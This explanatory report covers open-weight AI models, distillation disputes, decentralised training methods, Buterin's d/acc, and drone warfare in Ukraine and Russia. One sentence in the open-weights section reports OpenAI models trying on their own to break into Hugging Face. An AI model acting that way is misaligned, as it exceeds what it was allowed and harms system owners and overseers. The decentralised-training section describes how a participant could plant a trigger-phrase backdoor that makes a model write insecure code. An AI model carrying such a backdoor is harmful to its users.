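Outsiders can look for hidden biases in an open-weight model, measure how easily its safeguards fail and publish what they find without the developer's permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that DeepSeek's open models were more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) maintains that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true of one model at one moment, but it does not answer the objection that nobody can recall an open-weight model after a flaw comes to light.

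Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A company whose product runs on a closed model has to accept the developer's prices, rules and changes. With an open-weight model, it can keep the version it has or move to a different host, though it still depends on whoever owns the compute.

Defenders against cyberattacks also need strong models, and may need them without restrictions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, and that its staff fought them off, with some effort, with help from open-weight models. A closed model might refuse to analyse an attack because the request looks like preparation for one. But attackers can download the same open-weight models, and a small hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can use them for defence.

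Whether it is wise to release a model's weights may depend on the model. Releasing one that is some months behind the frontier adds little to what attackers can already do and gives many people a useful tool. Release could be reckless if the model were the first to make some kind of catastrophe easy. Developers would have to test for that before publishing the weights, and Moonshot published K3's only eleven days after the model's launch.

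### Distillation

Developers can use distillation to copy abilities from a model whose weights are closed. They send the model many problems, record its answers and train another model to give similar ones. For example, a company might collect 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems and use them to teach its own model how to plan a program. The company needs only an account with the stronger model's developer. Distillation is common, and DeepSeek openly used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

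On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The agencies also said that the companies used grey-market middlemen to get round bans on Chinese users, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. Anthropic had earlier alleged that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

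China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry's comparison has some force, but companies that publish weights generally invite others to build on them. The American companies' terms forbid using their models' answers to develop competing models, and the use of fake accounts suggests that the users knew this.

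A small set of excellent answers obtained through distillation could greatly improve a model late in its training, when developers teach it to reason and use tools with far fewer and more carefully chosen examples. The share of training data that came from distillation is therefore a poor measure of how much it helped. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, according to CyberScoop, and even 50 billion would be only 0.14 percent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max.

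Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, concluded that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. That is true of a company that only copies, as it was of Soviet chipmakers, but Chinese laboratories also develop their own methods, some of which American developers have adopted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more testable claim in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the advantage gained from distillation would fade as American companies got better at detecting it. If it does, the Chinese lag should grow. Part of the world's supply of free models might also disappear, since American companies have in effect been helping to pay for it.

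### American responses

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American open models, a shift for a country whose leading developers mostly keep their models closed. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND paper, note that China's plan also calls for open models. They recommend more support for American open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to choose permissive licences. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute wants American developers to offer open tools along with open models, and wants the government to avoid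 rules that prevent American models from spreading abroad while Chinese ones do.

The US government has done more to promote exports of complete packages of chips, cloud services and software. Its export programme accepts open-weight models in a package only if an American company adapts, secures and supports them. That may suit a ministry that wants one supplier for everything, but a start-up like the one behind JibuDocs wants a model it can download and change itself.

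American companies have shown that they can compete when they publish good models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, and by May 2026 developers had downloaded the larger one 37.8 million times, six times as often as any other model in its size class. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also started far ahead of most models of its size. These successes are still exceptions. In March 2026, Nvidia, Ai2 and the other newer American publishers had about 56 million downloads between them, against Qwen's 942 million. Meta and Nvidia released more open models in summer 2026. Nvidia has a particular reason to do this, because it sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model.

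### Permission to publish

The day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China reports that he also warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech. Chinese officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to some of the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Hsu takes this as a sign that China's generosity was always temporary.

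On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers a simpler licence for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

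The exemption covers Kimi K3, which is already public, but may not cover its successor. If the new model contained a listed technology, Moonshot would apparently need a licence to publish it, and officials could refuse even a simple licence. The draft would therefore leave Chinese developers largely free to publish open-weight models, but would give the government a legal way to stop them.

Chinese open-weight models clearly decentralise use, because neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can control what a Kenyan programmer does with a downloaded copy. They partly decentralise development, since others can modify the models but would need a great deal of compute to make the next generation. Chinese companies still decide whether to release their models, for as long as their government lets them.

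The US government can also restrict access, and in the summer of 2026 it briefly banned overseas use of Fable 5. An American company might challenge such an order in court, which a Chinese company could hardly do. But foreign users' access to the closed American model was still less secure than their access to Chinese open-weight models. The ban cut them off from Fable 5 at once, whereas a Chinese ban on new releases would leave all existing copies working.

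Those copies would slowly fall behind. A model that was eight months behind the frontier when Beijing stopped new open releases would be about 20 months behind a year later, apart from any improvements its users made. The harm would depend on which other models were available. Sunflower's developers have already moved some of their work from Qwen to Gemma, but they could do so only because Google had published a model that suited them.

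## Training AI on many owners' computers

People who rely on open-weight models have to wait for a company with a large data centre to train and release the next one. They could stop waiting if many owners pooled their computers over the internet to train a strong model. Several groups have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, but the largest runs have used about a thousandth of the compute that went into a frontier model of 2025.

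### Why ordinary training needs constant contact

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each take a different batch of text and calculate how the model's parameters should change to predict it better. Each chip's proposed changes are called its gradient. The chips average their gradients and all make the same change, so every copy of the model stays identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

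The chips also have to wait for one another, so one broken chip can hold up the rest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Meta owned the machines and could restart from a saved copy. Strangers' computers would drop out more often and might never come back.

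Slow connections are a bigger problem. At four bytes per parameter, the gradient for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. Sending it once over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about 320 seconds. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, needed only about 23 seconds to compute one training step for a model this size. If the chips made one such transfer after every step, they would be idle more than 90 percent of the time.

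### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that the sites can go much longer without contact. Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps (500 in the main experiment).
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference.
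4. An outer update averages the differences and applies the result to the shared model, which every site copies before the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. Plain averaging performed poorly in the experiments, so DiLoCo's outer update uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

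The sites can also compress what they send. If they round each number from four bytes to one, the 40 gigabytes in the earlier example become 10, which take 80 seconds to send. Sending them once every 100 steps takes an average of 0.8 seconds a step, 1/400 of the time needed to send the full 40 gigabytes every step.

In the main test, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. It scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. But the model was tiny and had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Later experiments were less favourable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from them that going from one site to eight harms the model as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times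 as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

DiLoCo spreads the machines out, but they can all still belong to one owner. Google DeepMind (2026) used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes this version, in which a central program merges the updates as soon as enough sites have sent theirs, and the other sites catch up later. Google's researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed every 13 seconds. Ordinary training spent 40 percent of the available chip time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 percent.

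Large companies have another reason to be interested, because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites. A government could connect its provincial data centres in the same way, so the technique may help centralised development at least as much as it helps volunteers.

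### The runs so far

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days in late 2024. Thirty sponsors lent it servers on three continents, each with eight H100 chips. The servers ran independently for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates. When all of them were in the United States, the exchange typically took 103 seconds and the chips spent 96 percent of their time calculating. When they were spread around the world, it typically took 469 seconds and the chips spent 83 percent of their time calculating. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy.

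For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. This is easier to spread across many owners' computers because the attempts can come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the machines do not have to stay synchronised. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

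Nous Research, another American start-up, began training its 40-billion-parameter model Consilience with approved participants only. Covenant AI then opened its run to anyone with suitable hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting model with earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter for each training token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured its compute.

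| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Compute (10²² operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 sponsors, up to 14 servers at once | 6 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at once | 48 | 67.1% |
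| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 outside machines, about 60 at once | 3 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta alone | 84 | 65.6% |

A rival project reported that Consilience did no better than guessing after its first training run. Covenant-72B used less compute than a model Meta had released almost three years earlier and did about as well, though it was slightly worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training data and recipes, which also make it hard to tell how much dispersed training lowered performance.

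Pluralis-8B is a cleaner test because Avraham and colleagues, who work for the company Pluralis Research, also ran part of the same training on a conventional cluster, with the same changes to the model. The dispersed run's training error was only slightly higher, although outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power in the pool, the dispersed run processed 63 percent as much text as an ordinary cluster of H100 chips training a similar model.

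Covenant AI's claim to the largest dispersed run is in dispute. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned company. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights. A model's parameter count alone is weak evidence of how much training it received.

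### How far behind the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI does not expect this to happen by 2030, because the organisers would have to gather far more machines. The largest volunteer computing project to date, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like the original GPT-4. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount could buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run. Epoch AI concludes that training networks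 might grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their 2025 size. The upper figure assumes they could pay contributors as well as Bitcoin does.

The 2026 runs in the table do not continue the trend. Covenant-72B used about as much compute as the largest runs Epoch AI had already counted, while twentyfold growth would have produced a run more than 20 times larger. One year is too short to show that growth has stopped, but frontier companies have also advanced since Grok 4.

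Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes dispersed networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than the United States or China. It credits Pluralis-8B to thousands of processors, but Pluralis counted 330 outside machines over the whole training run. The article is right that most of the world's computing power lies outside any one building. Epoch AI estimates that even the largest data centre holds less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute. However, most of the rest already has owners with their own uses for it.

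### Memory, links, cheats and money

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the model, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs more than a terabyte, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Covenant AI let anyone join, but expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

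One way round this is to give each machine only part of the model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 separate 48-gigabyte cards, using a method that reduces the memory each machine needs. Pluralis divided its model into seven consecutive stages and had each machine work on one. The machines then have to send each other intermediate results for every piece of text. A single transfer was 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit link, until Pluralis restricted the model's internal signals to a form that it could compress 100-fold. Even so, the processors in the five middle stages, where outsiders took part, were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent in the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran itself.

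Participants may also cheat by copying someone else's update or sending a harmful one. Covenant AI used a program to test whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions. Participants received a negative score if their update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them, because they had probably not done the work. The program also scaled updates so that no single one could dominate. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and the program accepted 16.9. These checks should catch laziness and crude sabotage, but they might miss a hostile intelligence service that did its share of the work properly while also teaching the model to write insecure code when it saw a certain phrase.

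INTELLECT-1 relied on donated computing time, and donations are unlikely to be enough to train a frontier model. Covenant AI rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, but such rewards are worth only what buyers will pay for the currency. Pluralis hopes to prevent any one participant from obtaining the complete weights, so that people would have to pay the network to use the model and the contributors could share the income. Such a model would have many owners, but outsiders could not download it and run it freely as they can Qwen or Kimi.

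The company organising each run also kept a good deal of control, including over what to build. Pluralis chose the model and the data, decided which machines could join, and ran its own machines in every stage. The first and last stages alone supplied 30 percent of the computing power. Only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join got in, mostly because Pluralis had limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time. Covenant AI's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that a court could order to stop.

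If larger runs became practical, governments would lose some of their ability to regulate AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are useful to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI likewise expects that rules for data centres will only reach models above a certain size, because smaller ones could be trained on dispersed computers.

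### Buterin's case for defence

Dispersed training would give powerful AI to people whom nobody had vetted, some of them hostile. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and so has a stake in decentralised systems, thinks a society can live with this if protective technologies advance faster than destructive ones. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin called the pursuit of this aim "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

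The programme includes vaccines, air filters and other protection against disease, physical infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, software that is hard to break into, and tools that help people judge what they read. Buterin argues that people who are easy to attack need a powerful protector, who can then oppress them. Where defence is easy, small communities can stay independent, as the Swiss did with the protection of their mountains.

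This is appealing when rival states do not share values, because nobody has to decide who deserves to hold the most power. Filtering indoor air protects a city no matter who releases a pathogen, and an American government would lose little if China copied the filters. But some defences, such as a good missile shield, also let a country attack others with less fear of retaliation.

Attack may be easier than defence, because an attacker can choose the weakest target while a defender has to protect them all. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the advantage can change as both sides improve. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability q, and that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with an average of 100 × q × (1 − q) usable flaws, which is 9 when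 q is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9. Better AI would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. But even when q is 0.99, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed.

Buterin took up this objection in a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity with biological weapons. He complained that the scenario lets the AI's destructive powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay much the same. An AI that could design such weapons could also help to design vaccines and sensors. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but designing a defence is only part of the work. People also have to manufacture air filters and install them in millions of buildings, while a pathogen spreads by itself.

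A further objection is that open societies usually improve their defences after something has gone wrong, which does not help if they cannot recover from the first disaster. Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he accepted that speeding up good technologies might not be enough. He proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running.

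The pause would apply only to industrial-scale hardware, so it would not cover training dispersed across consumer machines. Pluralis deliberately built its run around consumer graphics cards. As long as such runs use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model, a government could ignore them during a pause. If they caught up, nobody could halt them without controlling ordinary people's computers, which Buterin wants to avoid. The qualities that would protect a network from a dictator would also protect it from a democratic government with a good reason to stop it.

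In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin doubts that a balance among many competing AIs, each keeping the others in check, would be stable, partly because keeping Ethereum decentralised has taken so much effort. The proposed pause would itself give three international bodies more power over computing than any government has now. It would also work only if both the United States and China put the chip in their machines.

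## Drone development in Ukraine and Russia

Small groups have had far more success in building weapons than in training frontier models. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, hundreds of Ukrainian companies have developed drones for an army with fewer men and guns than its enemy. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) reports that drones now cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the front-line zone. Russia also began with volunteer workshops, but its defence ministry then took over much of the work. The war is therefore the closest thing to a live comparison of dispersed and state-directed development of military technology. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine's government buys millions of drones in bulk and Russia's still gets many of its ideas from amateurs.

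### How Ukrainian units get their drones

Brave1, a state-backed cluster for military technology, gives grants to developers and runs an online shop for army units, Brave1 Market. Censor.NET's *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points* describes how units earn points for each verified hit on a Russian target and for reconnaissance, supply and evacuation missions, then spend them in the shop on equipment they choose and order directly from the manufacturer. A state system called DOT-Chain Defence handles payment and delivery. In June 2026, goods in stock took an average of eight days to arrive, down from 10–14 days, according to ministry figures in Censor.NET's *E-points program sets record*.

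The government decides what earns points but leaves the choice of weapon to people who know local conditions. A drone crew knows which frequencies the Russians are jamming on its stretch of the front this week. Hayek thought no central board could collect this kind of local, short-lived knowledge.

Manufacturers quickly learn how well their drones work because they can see how each one ranks, how many missions it has flown and which units use it most. Units can also modify drones themselves, because points buy cameras, receivers, controllers and software as well as finished products, according to Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus*. If the Russians start jamming a new frequency, for example, a crew can swap the receiver and tell the maker what worked. A maker that ignores the problem will lose orders to one that solves it. The ministry pays up to 70 percent of the price in advance, which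 helps small firms expand production.

Elina Ribakova and Lucas Risinger, whom Horowitz and colleagues quote, wrote that a product could go from prototype to the front "within weeks". This is their impression, not an average over many designs, but official approvals also suggest a fast pace. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, more than six a day.

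Direct ordering is still the smaller part of the system. By October 2026, one in five of the drones the state procurement agency bought reached the troops through DOT-Chain Defence, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*. The ministry also sends large shipments of small attack drones to the front, and civilian fundraisers give thousands more to particular units, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинският "Amazon за войната" доставя бойни дронове на фронта*, a Bulgarian article based on Business Insider reporting.

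The points scheme probably makes drone supply less even. A unit with good drones hits more targets, earns more points and buys more good drones, while an equally skilled unit that starts with poor ones falls behind. Concentrating drones this way may be the best use of scarce equipment, but infantry still need protection where the local drone crews are weak. The ministry's shipments can make up some of the difference.

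Using many kinds of drone also causes problems. Brigades with different drones may be unable to share batteries or spare parts, and pilots who move between them may need retraining. Buyers also struggle to compare so many products. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that some of the AI targeting systems that makers rushed to the front early in the war did not work well. In the same article, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone-software company The Fourth Law, called for standard tests.

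### Output figures and who supplies them

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2026 vary widely. Horowitz and colleagues expect five to six million unmanned systems of all kinds, up from about four million in 2025. The government planned to buy about seven million attack drones. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told UA.News that Ukraine would make eight or nine million small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. A deputy defence minister, asking allies for money, said that Ukraine had the capacity to make 20 million military drones a year if they paid for them.

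News reports can exaggerate even official figures. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October that deliveries to its procurement agency had grown to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, an increase of almost 270 percent. Powers (2026) reported this under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, which overstated the increase and treated deliveries to one agency as national production.

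Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia has exceeded the output of conventional* (2026) reports a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that Russia was making about 5,800 long-range Geran attack drones a month in August 2026, or about 190 a day. In January, Ukraine's commander-in-chief had warned that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Lytvyn, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026). His figure may include other types of drone, but Ukraine also has reason to stress the threat when it asks for air defences.

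### From Russian garages to state factories

Russia's most successful cheap attack drone began outside its official arms industry. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how volunteers working closely with soldiers built the first Molniya drones from foam and plywood in garage workshops. After the design proved effective, the government paid for mass production and put a company in charge of it. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, while the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone with similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second Molniya model and 400 Lancets.

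Kronshtadt, a company that depended on government contracts and worked closely with state research institutes, did much worse. It had promoted a system of coordinated drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had ever used one in combat. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy because it had lost a strategic investor, its debts were growing, and more and more subcontractors were suing it.

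Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said he was fully satisfied with decentralised production and specifically mentioned garage workshops. His ministry could wait for results from the front and pay to copy the most successful workshop, instead of having to predict which one would succeed. This avoids much of the trouble that Qian and Xu expected when central funders choose among untested projects.

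Russia got other designs from abroad. Iran supplied its Shahed drones and the knowledge to make them, and Russia produced them in large factories as the Geran. Russian engineers have since improved the navigation and added jet engines. Russia launched 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 and 1,400 in part of 2026, according to Ukrainian figures reported by UNN.

Russia was also the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers. These trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and range. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes one Russian army's plan from summer 2025 for attacking supply routes 5 to 10 kilometres beyond the front. The plan allotted 560 drones a day, 111 of them fibre-optic, to a stretch of about 32 kilometres.

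### Rubicon

Belousov created the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies in August 2024 to do research, buy equipment, train crews and fight. Good ideas had been spreading unevenly through the Russian army, and volunteers had provided much of the funding for drone units. Rubicon absorbed some of the best volunteer units and could take experienced crews from ordinary brigades, according to Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia's Rubikon Center* (2026), which summarises an analysis by former US Marine Rob Lee and former Ukrainian marine Dmytro Putiata. Rubicon paid them as much as special forces.

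Rubicon's crews get equipment directly from manufacturers and tell them what needs changing, according to a Ukrainian version of the analysis in Babel. The crews also teach other units, so an instructor who has learned to find Ukrainian drone pilots can train crews on another part of the front within weeks. An independent workshop has no authority to train anyone.

The centre's early results were impressive. Lee told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that Rubicon's attacks on supply lines were a key reason Russia retook almost all of its Kursk region in early 2025. Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian group that supports drone reconnaissance, called Rubicon Russia's best technological unit and praised its management. Because her praise comes from an opponent, it is more persuasive than the Russian defence ministry's claims that Rubicon has destroyed tens of thousands of Ukrainian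 drones.

Rubicon was only partly centralised. The ministry concentrated money and talent but largely let crews choose their methods. Ukrainian soldiers who had fought Rubicon told 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, that its crews received plenty of equipment and used it as they saw fit.

Expanding Rubicon has been harder. It grew from about 1,450 people in spring 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and lowered its recruitment standards to do so. Its commander left to run a new drone brigade and took about 600 specialists with him. Some officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the research departments. Rubicon also kept taking crews from front-line brigades, which weakened those brigades' reconnaissance and fire support. Ukraine had made the same mistake earlier when it built up its own large drone formations.

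### Chinese parts and American chips

Neither country can build its drones without foreign electronics. In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components. By 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 percent, according to Horowitz and colleagues, as Ukrainian manufacturers replaced Chinese suppliers whose friendliness towards Russia worried Kyiv. Hundreds of independent workshops can therefore all depend on one foreign government's decisions.

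Russia uses Chinese motors and batteries, but many of the chips that let its drones recognise targets are American designs. CSIS examined 705 sensors, processors and memory units that could support AI and that Ukrainian investigators had found in Russian drones. US-based companies had made more than half, and Chinese companies less than 9 percent. Ukrainian military intelligence, which compiled the data, wants tighter sanctions and so benefits from drawing attention to Western parts. The figures also reflect only where each manufacturer has its headquarters, and many of the American chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong.

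### AI guidance under jamming

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach the target. Software can take over for the last part of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv in which a pilot selected a moving car and let go of the controls once the screen confirmed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. In combat, this system takes over for the last 500 metres.

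AI-guided drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones that year, and only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to a CSIS study reported by Breaking Defense (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how the technology spread to small drones in 2025 and to drones with a range of about 150 miles in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry said that by September 2026 the number of hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since January.

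The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for as little as $150. The company claims that the module multiplies a drone's hit rate by two to five and adds 10 to 20 percent to its price, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. If the company's figures are right, each hit would cost 40 to 78 percent less, though the benefit must depend on how much jamming a drone meets.

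In September the ministry and Brave1 ran the first large test with the same conditions for every maker. Seven companies' drones each had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. Six passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The test showed that the technology works, but three attempts were too few to rank the products reliably, because a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing.

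Ukraine also uses AI to share what its many units see. Delta, the army's battlefield management software, includes a module that searches live video for Russian equipment. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's new AI centre, said the module detects about 70 percent of that equipment and takes about 2.2 seconds to find a target. The 70 percent figure leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal if a drone acts on the module's detections. Video from many units is more useful in a single system, so Ukraine has reason to centralise this part of drone warfare.

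Guidance software can follow a target without identifying it. The Molniya's system tracks a moving object that stands out from the background once the operator has selected it, and CSIS found that every mass-produced version had some capability of this kind. This simple method, which works on thousands of cheap drones, has proved more useful to Russia than Kronshtadt's ambitious swarms.

### Who chooses the target

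As of late 2026, a human still selects the target in most of the AI-guided attacks that either side has described, and the exceptions are mainly Russian. CSIS reports that V2U drones recovered by Ukrainians in mid-2025 had modems that let an operator communicate with them, but those recovered that autumn had none. The later drones had to find and choose their own targets using a camera and a small computer.

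In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. They could read the code because the Nvidia computers inside two of the drones were not encrypted. The code specified what the drones had been trained to attack, and the drone that missed had probably been aiming at propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times summarised.

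CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route to attack a group of vehicles and civilians. The evidence for autonomy is weaker in this case because V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved.

Russian targeting software is still unreliable. In December 2026, Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and that automatic target recognition was causing many errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Russia nevertheless plans to put AI in more of its long-range weapons in 2027.

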